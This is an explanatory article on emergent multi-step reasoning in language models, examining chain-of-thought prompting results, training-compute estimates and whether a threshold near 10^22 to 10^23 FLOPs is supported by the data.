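# Emergent Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models and the Threshold Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs

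## Training compute, prompting and what "emergent" means

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, adding one word or part of a word at a time. In 2022, researchers comparing small and large models reported that prompting a model to write out its steps lowered small models' scores on multi-step reasoning problems, such as school math word problems, but raised the scores of very large models. On other tasks, including three-digit addition, every model below a certain size did about as badly as guessing, while larger ones did much better. The researchers called abilities of this kind "emergent". On several tasks, models began to beat guessing once their training had used a little more than 10^22 arithmetic operations, and written-out reasoning began to clearly help with mathematics at about 10^23. Researchers still disagree about what caused these jumps in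 scores, and some doubt that the underlying abilities jumped at all.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

Before training starts, a program splits the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words from a fixed list. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the stored numbers by which it multiplies its input at each stage.

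At first these numbers are random, and so are the predictions. The training program then works through an enormous amount of text. At each position it compares the predicted probabilities with the token that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call this stage pre-training. If the model can add afterwards, it learned to do so by predicting text in which people add, since it isn't taught addition separately.

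The size of a model can mean its number of parameters or the amount of text behind it, and a developer can trade one for the other. Much of the work on emergence therefore ranks models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the training took. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A good estimate needs only the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

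C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each training token. The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, which adds four.

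GPT-3 makes a convenient example, because Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of it, all on 300 billion tokens. The second largest, known as GPT-3 13B, has 12.85 billion parameters:

6 × 12.85 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs

A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 268 days to perform 2.3 × 10^22 of them. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, took 2.25 × 10^20 FLOPs to train, and the largest, with 175 billion, took 3.1 × 10^23. No GPT-3 model falls between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, so any change in that range appears on a graph as a single step, even if it might look gradual with more models.

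The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and, according to Brown and colleagues, usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total compute. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token, which is false for some designs. Models trained with the same compute can also differ in size. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla 70 billion, yet each took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports estimates from two fitting methods of the best compute budget for a 10-billion-parameter model, 1.3 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. A budget of 10^22 FLOPs therefore corresponds roughly to ten billion parameters, but only for models trained on a few hundred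 billion tokens.

### Why smooth progress was the expectation

The quantity that pre-training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The loss of the model is the average over all T tokens of a text:

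L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, and the loss falls from there as the model learns about language.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that loss followed a power law across models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, meaning that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor also multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. The exponents were small, and doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for optimally allocated compute was about 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. On that fit, the step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOPs brings the same proportional gain as the step from 10^19 to 10^20, with no break in the curve where the reasoning results of 2022 changed direction.

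Many later versions of the law add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor L∞ is there because nobody can predict text perfectly. It is the loss that an ideal model would still have, or, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) puts it, the entropy of the token sequences themselves. The law is a fit to observations and has no agreed derivation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) lists the reason for the power law among the questions that remain unclear.

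The trend held up well as an observation, though. Brown and colleagues extended it by two more orders of magnitude of compute and saw at most a slight departure. Task scores often rose with scale too. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 7% correctly and the largest 71%, and each model scored higher than the next smaller one. Kaplan and colleagues had written that language modelling performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with scale, and a reader in 2021 had good reason to expect the same of arithmetic or reasoning.

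### Standard and chain-of-thought prompting

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most users want answers. Prompting gets answers from the model, without changing its parameters, by presenting the task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular, the text starts with a few solved examples and ends with a new question. If the examples contain only questions and final answers, this is called standard prompting.

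In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a single change by writing the reasoning into each example, between the question and the answer. In their illustration, the example question is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

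| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the tennis-ball example, written by the researchers | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls; 5 + 6 = 11; so 11 |
| Answer to the apple question, produced by the model | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3 apples left; 3 + 6 = 9; so 9 (right) |

In most of the mathematics tests, the prompt contained eight worked examples of this sort. These examples were the only cue to reason in steps, and the model continued their pattern.

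The idea of having a model write out its steps before answering was older. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, built a dataset of 100,000 algebra questions with written rationales and trained models to produce such rationales. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, gave models a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps. To add 29 and 57, the model first wrote that 9 plus 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then added the tens, and then gave 86. They mostly fine-tuned their models, training them further on examples of the task, but also tried prompts alone.

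Researchers had a mechanical reason to expect intermediate steps to help. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before producing its next token, whether the problem is easy or hard. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Writing intermediate steps therefore allows more computation before the answer and adds partial results to the input, where the network can reuse them.

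Judging any such score requires knowing the random baseline, the score a model would get by guessing. The baseline is 25% for questions with four options and practically zero for three-digit addition, which has 1,999 possible sums. Scores also vary around the baseline by chance. One part of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, has 1,500 questions with three possible answers each, and Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for it. A model could easily score 34% on it by chance, since the baseline is about 33%.

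### Two definitions of "emergent"

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called these sudden improvements "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. (Jason Wei, then at Google Research, is also the first author of the chain-of-thought prompting paper.) They started from the general idea, rooted in the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that enough change in quantity can make a system behave in a qualitatively different way. They used a narrower definition for language models, in which an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...".

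On its own, that definition would also cover an ability that grows slowly and steadily from nothing, so two further conditions narrow it. Extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and performance stays near the random baseline up to some critical scale, then rises well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues call this change a phase transition, meaning "a dramatic change in overall behavior" that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Physicists use the term for events such as water freezing, and whether the term fits these curves is disputed.

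The second definition covers techniques, meaning ways of prompting or training a model. A technique is emergent if, compared with leaving it out, it "shows no improvement or is harmful" until researchers apply it to a large enough model. Three-digit addition falls under the first definition and chain-of-thought prompting under the second. On a graph, an ability emerges where its curve rises above the random baseline, while a technique emerges where the curve with it crosses the curve without it. For chain-of-thought prompting, that point is the crossover scale, the training compute at which worked steps stop lowering a score and start raising it. A model can do far better than chance on a set of problems and still be below the crossover scale for them.

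Neither definition includes a number of FLOPs. Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and might fall with better data. The abilities they list appear at scales from about 9 × 10^19 FLOPs, for adding eight-digit numbers with a scratchpad after fine-tuning, to 2.5 × 10^24, for a test of what a word means in context. They also had no strict rule for "near-random". Two of them classified the curves for the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of tests, by hand and agreed on the labels. They acknowledged that this could be subjective but thought any formula would have the same bias.

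*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) calls theirs the most used definition in the current literature. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. The paper argues that if developers had only ever built large models, nobody could have called any of their abilities emergent, even though the models would be exactly the same. This is a fair complaint about the word, but it weakens the finding less, because a curve that stays flat and then climbs needs explaining whatever we call it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) documents a looser usage, in which "emergent" means any ability that a model has without explicit training for it. GPT-3's general knowledge would qualify in that sense, even though it grew smoothly.

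### The puzzle

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts steady improvement in loss with abrupt improvement on specific tasks. It argues that scaling laws for loss had brought model building closer to engineering than trial and error, because developers could calculate in advance what a given improvement would cost. But while GPT-3's loss fell steadily as model size increased, its accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% at every size under 6 billion parameters, then 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

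Even here, the threshold depends on what counts as the jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition in GPT-3 at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, but the model trained with that much compute still got more than nine in ten sums wrong, and most of the improvement comes at higher compute. Estimates for chain-of-thought prompting vary in a similar way. In their paper, chain-of-thought prompting begins to outperform standard prompting at 10^23 FLOPs, while *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post by Wei and Tay (2022), reports substantial gains at 10^24.

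Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's score on one task to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting it for a season. Loss is an average over the training text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so the score on sums can jump while the loss curve stays smooth. This doesn't explain why scores on addition should stay flat over several orders of magnitude and then rise sharply. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

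## What the 2022 experiments measured

The finding that writing out reasoning steps hurts small models and helps large ones comes mainly from one study. Wei, Wang and colleagues gave the same models the same questions with standard and chain-of-thought prompting, then compared the percentages of correct final answers.

### The design of the chain-of-thought study

The experiments used five sets of math word problems that vary in how many steps they require. A typical question in SVAMP asks for the price of a $76 pack of DVDs after a $25 discount, which takes one subtraction. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems, is harder. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. To find his profit, a solver has to calculate the increase in value ($120,000), the new value ($200,000) and the total spent ($130,000), then subtract to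 get $70,000. ASDiv and MAWPS consist mostly of easier problems, and AQuA has 254 algebra questions with five answer options each.

The researchers wrote eight worked solutions by hand and used them as the examples for every set except AQuA, for which they took four examples from its training questions. A model scored a point for a correct final answer, regardless of its reasoning.

The researchers tested five sizes of Google's LaMDA, three of Google's PaLM and four of OpenAI's GPT-3, along with UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They didn't train any of these models further. They always used the model's most probable next token instead of sampling at random. Because the order of the examples in a prompt can change the answers, they averaged LaMDA's scores over five shuffled orders. The order made little difference to those scores,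 so they used a single order for the other models.

The GPT-3 results call for some caution. The researchers used the models through OpenAI's public interface and had to presume their sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had also trained these versions further to follow instructions, and the compute figures for GPT-3 don't include that training, which may have mattered a lot. In the first version of the paper, from January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model called "davinci" and described its results as comparable to those of the largest LaMDA, which solved 14.8% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. A later model, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9%. If both have 175 billion parameters, as the researchers presumed of the second, much of the difference probably comes from OpenAI's later training.

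The comparison between the two prompts was also cleaner in 2022 than it would be today, because models then usually answered directly if the examples did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between the reasoning that a prompt draws out of a large base model and the reasoning that newer models write under any prompt because developers trained them to do so with reinforcement learning. Researchers at Wharton found that asking later models to think step by step lengthened response times by 20–80%, often for negligible gains in accuracy. The 2022 experiments measured the crossover scale on models that had learned mostly by predicting text.

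### Where the curves cross on GSM8K

The chain-of-thought paper gives model sizes but no training compute. The table below combines its GSM8K scores with compute figures from an appendix to the emergence paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. That appendix lists some LaMDA models under slightly different sizes, such as 8.6 billion parameters for the 8B model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Standard prompting (%) | Chain-of-thought prompting (%) | Change (points) |
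|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 4.1 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA 2B | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA 8B | 6.8 × 10^21 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 350M | 6.4 × 10^20 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
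| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower with worked steps than without them, and all five with more than 60 billion scored higher. UL2, at 20 billion, hardly changed (4.1% to 4.4%). Codex, whose size the paper doesn't give, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%.

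The losses are small in absolute terms because the small models could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. LaMDA 8B got about 42 of the 1,319 questions right with standard prompting and about 21 with chain-of-thought prompting, while PaLM 540B improved from about 236 to about 750. Chain-of-thought prompting did lower the small models' scores, but LaMDA 8B was too inaccurate to be useful for such problems with either prompt.

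LaMDA's crossover lies between its 8B and 68B models, or between 6.8 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. The range is 1.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 3.7 × 10^22 to 2.9 × 10^23 for PaLM. The upper end is 18 times the lower end for LaMDA and 26 times for GPT-3. Chain-of-thought scores for Google's 29B LaMDA and OpenAI's 13B GPT-3, both trained with about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, would have narrowed those two ranges, but the study doesn't include them.

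A single crossover scale for all three families would have to lie between PaLM 8B and LaMDA 68B, or between about 3.7 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. But the families needn't share one. PaLM 8B and LaMDA 8B are nearly the same size, but PaLM 8B was trained on 780 billion tokens and LaMDA 8B on 132 billion, and the texts differed. Within the LaMDA family, the 68B model was trained on more than twice as many tokens as the 8B model, so the two differ in both size and amount of training data.

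### How much of the drop is noise

With so few correct answers, a handful of lucky or unlucky questions can change the picture. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For LaMDA 8B, p₁ is 0.032, p₂ is 0.016 and n is 1,319, which gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The drop of 1.6 points is about 2.7 times the standard error. If worked steps made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred tests, so the drop is probably real. For PaLM 8B, the drop and the standard error are both 0.8 points, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about a third of the time.

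The same calculation gives 2.3 standard errors for the loss of GPT-3 6.7B and 2.5 for the gain of LaMDA 68B. Both are reasonably convincing, especially since the two smaller GPT-3 models and the two smaller LaMDA models also lost points. The drop for PaLM 8B, which sets the lower end of the shared range, is the least convincing. Without it, GPT-3 6.7B has the most training compute of the models with a convincing loss, so the range runs from 1.2 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, a factor of ten.

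Both scores came from the same set of questions, but the formula is meant for scores from separate sets. If a model tended to solve the same problems under both prompts, the true error would be smaller than the formula gives. An exact test would need the results for each question.

The formula also leaves out the wording of the examples, which affects scores. Wei, Wang and colleagues had two more members of the team write their own solutions to the same eight example problems. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% with the original solutions, 15.5% and 17.6% with the new ones, and 11.1% with a deliberately concise set. All four sets beat standard prompting, which scored 6.5%, so the gain at this size doesn't depend on one particular set. But the gap between the best and worst sets is 6.5 points, four times the drop in LaMDA 8B's score. The researchers tested only the largest LaMDA this way, and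 a different set of examples might have moved the crossover.

### Tasks on which small models gained

The pattern is clearest on GSM8K. On other tasks, some of the smaller models scored higher with chain-of-thought prompting. The next table gives scores for the three models closest to 8 billion parameters, with standard prompting first and chain-of-thought prompting second.

| Task | LaMDA 8B (%) | GPT-3 6.7B (%) | PaLM 8B (%) |
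|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 4.3 → 3.4 | 6.1 → 3.1 | 15.1 → 16.8 |
| ASDiv | 5.9 → 5.0 | 8.6 → 3.6 | 23.7 → 25.2 |
| MAWPS (average of four parts) | 5.3 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 3.5 | 26.2 → 30.5 |
| MultiArith (one part of MAWPS) | 5.2 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| Last letters of two words | 1.5 → 11.5 | no score | 2.6 → 18.8 |
| Sports understanding | 50.0 → 52.1 | 0.0 → 4.4 | 55.1 → 75.2 |

Worked steps raised PaLM 8B's score on every math set except GSM8K. Most of its gain on MAWPS came from MultiArith, the part with the most steps, where it went from about 25 correct answers out of 600 to about 95. That change is too large to be noise. Because the same model improved on MultiArith but not on the harder GSM8K, the crossover scale must depend on the task as well as the model family. On MAWPS, a scale shared by the three families would lie between GPT-3 6.7B and PaLM 8B, at 1.2 to 3.7 × 10^22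 FLOPs, which is lower than the range for GSM8K.

LaMDA 8B and GPT-3 6.7B lost points on the same math sets. PaLM 8B was trained with 5.5 times as much compute as LaMDA 8B and about three times as much as GPT-3 6.7B, so training compute fits the ranking of the three models better than parameter count does. Differences in training text could also produce this ranking, and three models are too few to separate that effect from the effect of compute.

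In the last-letter task, a model must give the final letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Every model tested on two-word names did better with worked steps, including the smallest, LaMDA 420M, which rose from 0.3% to 1.6%. If there is a crossover for this task, it lies below 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, the smallest amount of compute tested. Accuracy on the task stayed close to zero for most of the range of scales, and high scores required large models. With worked steps, LaMDA 68B reached 52.0% on two-word names and PaLM 62B reached 85.0%. On three-word names, when the examples in the prompt had only two words, every model of 8 billion parameters or fewer scored zero with or without worked steps, while PaLM 62B reached 59.6% with them.

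The sports understanding task is to judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and guessing gives 50%. Worked steps raised PaLM 8B's score from near 50% to 75.2%, and even LaMDA 2B's from 49.3% to 57.5%. The gain for GPT-3 6.7B means little, because its scores of 0% and 4.4% are both far below 50%.

Worked steps sometimes lowered the scores of large models too. PaLM 62B lost 1.5 points on SVAMP. GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, and from 90.9% to 88.8% on the simplest part of MAWPS, which needs a single operation. LaMDA 137B dropped 4.9 points on AQuA, but that is only about 1.3 standard errors because the test has just 254 questions. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that worked steps help most when the model is large, the task is hard and needs several steps, and standard prompting improves little with scale. GSM8K is such a task,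 which is partly why the crossover is so clear there.

### Which part of the worked steps helps

A prompt with worked solutions gets the model to write down an equation, gives it more tokens to compute with before the answer, and may help it access relevant material from its training. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately with three altered prompts. In the first, the examples contained only the equation before the answer. In the second, a row of dots of the same length replaced the equation. In the third, the full reasoning came after the answer, too late to influence it. The scores are for LaMDA 137B.

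| Prompt | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | ASDiv (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

On SVAMP and ASDiv, the equation alone brought most of the benefit. On MAWPS it brought about half, and on GSM8K none. The researchers attribute the GSM8K result to the difficulty of turning its questions directly into an equation. In one question, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which applies the percentage to the minutes and also gets the arithmetic wrong. With a full chain of thought, it first calculated the second score as 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then reached the correct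 total of 9.

The dots didn't help on any of the four sets, so extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement, at least in this setup. This is a fairly weak test of the idea that more computation helps, because the rows of dots were shorter than a written solution and LaMDA had not been trained to use them. A model might learn to use such tokens if its training rewarded their use.

Putting the reasoning after the answer worked no better than standard prompting on the math sets, so the examples didn't work simply by helping the model access relevant knowledge. On the last-letter task, LaMDA 137B scored 77.5% with the reasoning first and 0.0% with the reasoning last. However, Wei, Tay and colleagues cite an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues in which putting explanations after the answers in the examples did improve results, but only for the 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher.

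These tests are good evidence that large models use the content of the steps they write. They don't explain why writing steps hurt smaller models, because the researchers ran them only on large models, which the steps already helped. Testing dots or bare equations on LaMDA 8B might have shown which part of a worked solution made it perform worse.

### Thresholds for other abilities

Chain-of-thought prompting is one entry in a longer list that Wei, Tay and colleagues drew up from their own and other researchers' results.

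| Ability or technique | Models | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with a scratchpad, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | helps from 9 × 10^19 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | LaMDA | harmful up to 7 × 10^21, helpful at 10^23 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | above chance at 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | above chance at 2 × 10^22 |
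| The same, with two-digit multiplication | LaMDA | above chance at 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | at chance up to about 10^22, well above it at 3–5 × 10^23 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K | LaMDA | helps from 10^23 |
| Estimating whether its own answer is true | a model from the AI company Anthropic | better than the usual method at 2.6 × 10^23 |
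| "Let's think step by step", with no worked examples | GPT-3 | helps at 3.1 × 10^23 |

The numbers mark different kinds of points. For arithmetic, 2 × 10^22 is the compute of the smallest GPT-3 model that beat guessing. For MMLU, 10^22 is roughly the compute of the largest models that did no better than guessing. The models that did better used 30 to 50 times as much, so the scores don't show where in that gap the improvement began. The same is true of instruction-following, where the smallest model that fine-tuning helped used about 18 times as much compute as the largest model it harmed.

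An average can also hide earlier improvements. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* divides MMLU by subject. It lists seven subjects, including anatomy and high-school statistics, as emergent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which took 8.5 × 10^21 FLOPs to train, and another 44 as emergent in the 70-billion-parameter version. So the claim that MMLU emerges above 10^22 FLOPs applies to the average across subjects, and scores on some subjects rose above chance with less compute.

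Nye and colleagues obtained their scratchpad result with fine-tuned models, while the models in the chain-of-thought study saw only a few examples in a prompt. Writing out intermediate steps can thus help a model trained with a thousandth of the compute LaMDA needed to benefit on GSM8K, provided the task is narrow and the model has been fine-tuned on it. A figure such as 10^23 FLOPs therefore can't be the general minimum of training compute a network needs to use written steps.

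The emergence paper contains a few numerical errors, so its compute figures are worth checking against the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. The appendix lists 2.65 × 10^22 FLOPs for Anthropic's model with 52 billion parameters and 850 billion training tokens, but the formula gives 2.65 × 10^23, which matches the paper's main list. The appendix figure would also mean that the model used less compute than Anthropic's 12-billion-parameter model, which trained on the same number of tokens. The scratchpad model is labeled "40M" in the text and "57M" in the appendix, and the larger number fits the stated compute. For chain-of-thought prompting, the main list gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs and the appendix gives 1.20 × 10^23 for the same LaMDA model, a difference too small to matter.

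### How 10^22 became attached to chain-of-thought prompting

The first version of the chain-of-thought paper, in January 2022, gave the threshold as "around 100B parameters", not in FLOPs. Its main results came from LaMDA alone. By August 2022, when a journal published the emergence paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues had converted this to 10^23 training FLOPs.

A month later, *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an article by Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gave a different exponent. It says chain-of-thought prompting does worse on grade-school math "until a critical size (10^22 FLOPs)" and substantially better from there. The scores don't support this. The two tested models closest to 10^22, LaMDA 8B just below it and GPT-3 6.7B just above it, both lost points. Even PaLM 8B, at nearly 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, showed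 no gain on GSM8K.

The article doesn't explain the number. It may be a mistake, or someone may have read it off a graph. If straight lines join the scores of LaMDA 8B and LaMDA 68B on a logarithmic scale of compute, the lines for chain-of-thought and standard prompting cross at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. This apparent crossover near 10^22 would result from drawing lines between two distant points, with no model tested in between.

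In their Google blog post of November 2022, Wei and Tay used 10^22 only for arithmetic and for MMLU, on which models beat guessing somewhere above that scale. For chain-of-thought prompting they gave 10^24, the approximate compute of PaLM 540B, which had PaLM's best result. That figure is well above the crossover, since chain-of-thought prompting had already tripled the score of PaLM 62B, which used about a ninth of the compute. Within a year, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOPs had all appeared for the same technique in articles with Wei as first author. Only 10^23 matches the first clear gain on GSM8K.

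The threshold in parameters had a similar history. The final version of the chain-of-thought paper places the gains at about 100 billion parameters and reports harm to most models below 10 billion. UL2 is the only model in the paper with a stated size between 10 and 60 billion. The paper's tables also show gains for LaMDA 68B and PaLM 62B, and PaLM 62B's was one of the largest in the study. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) nevertheless reported that the technique brings no gain below 100 billion parameters and may do harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still gives 100 billion as the typical minimum in 2026.

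## The case that abilities appear at a critical scale

A threshold can exist even if nobody has located it well. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that many abilities appear at a threshold of scale. If they are right, developers who test small models learn little about what the next large one will be able to do.

### Anderson's argument and its use in AI

The idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from them how large collections of particles behave, because that behaviour is not "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". For example, ammonia is a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule from a living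 organism, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it has a fixed left- or right-handed form that ammonia lacks.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. Uranium changes sharply because it sustains a chain reaction only above a critical mass. Specialisation develops more gradually, as a community grows and more of its members can take up work other than farming.

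Steinhardt gave four examples from the history of AI. Statistical machine translation, which Warren Weaver proposed in 1949, became practical in the 1980s, when computers could store millions of sentences. Neural networks overtook simpler methods once they had enough data and computing power. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform new tasks from a prompt. The fourth example is "grokking", in which a small network masters its training problems within 1,000 steps but fails on new ones until about 100,000 steps, when it suddenly starts solving them. Steinhardt concluded that extrapolation undermines itself, because past trends have kept breaking, which suggests that current ones will too.

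Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence, as Steinhardt admitted in a follow-up, *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains*, which relies on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology. The examples also differ in kind, since cheaper storage affected which methods researchers could try and grokking is a change in what a single network can do. Only the prompting example closely resembles the jumps that Wei, Tay and colleagues collected.

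Ganguli and colleagues were concerned that if developers can't foresee a model's specific abilities, they can't foresee the harmful ones either. Besides three-digit addition, they cited MMLU, on which every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. They also cited Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

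The programming result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a success rate that doubles when the model doubles in size could be following a steady power law. Under that law, a model a hundred times smaller would succeed about 0.1% of the time, and the curve would look flat for most of its length on a graph with a linear vertical axis.

### Why flat scores defeat extrapolation

The claim that nobody could have predicted these jumps has a mathematical basis. Suppose that accuracy starts at the random baseline and then follows an S-shaped curve:

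a(C) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−s × (log₁₀ C − m)))

Here g is the random baseline and C is the training compute. The midpoint m is the power of ten at which accuracy is halfway between g and 100%, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A forecast requires both m and s.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the largest model so far took 10^22 FLOPs to train. The standard error of a score near 25% is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The table gives the true accuracy at each scale for three curves.

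| Curve | 10^21 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^23 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 22.5, s = 8 | 25.0% | 26.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| m = 23, s = 4 | 25.0% | 26.3% | 62.5% | 98.7% |
| m = 24, s = 2 | 25.2% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 62.5% |

Up to 10^22 FLOPs, the three curves stay within one percentage point of each other and within one standard error of guessing. At 10^23 they are up to 65 points apart. Any combination for which s × (m − 22) is at least 4 would fit the early scores about equally well, and so would a flat line at 25%. Distinguishing the 25.2% in the bottom row from guessing would take over 200,000 questions.

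Tests with free answers have a similar limit. If a model gets none of 1,319 problems right, the number in GSM8K, its true success rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)^1,319 = 0.05

which is about 0.23%. At any higher rate, a score of zero would turn up less than one time in twenty. There is no lower limit, and this matters for forecasting. Suppose that the success rate grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. A model with a rate of 0.2% at 10^22 FLOPs would then have successors that reach 20% at 10^24. If the rate at 10^22 were 0.0002%, they would reach 20% only at 10^27. A score of zero is compatible with both. The smaller models' scores of zero on three-word names in the last-letter task leave the same question open.

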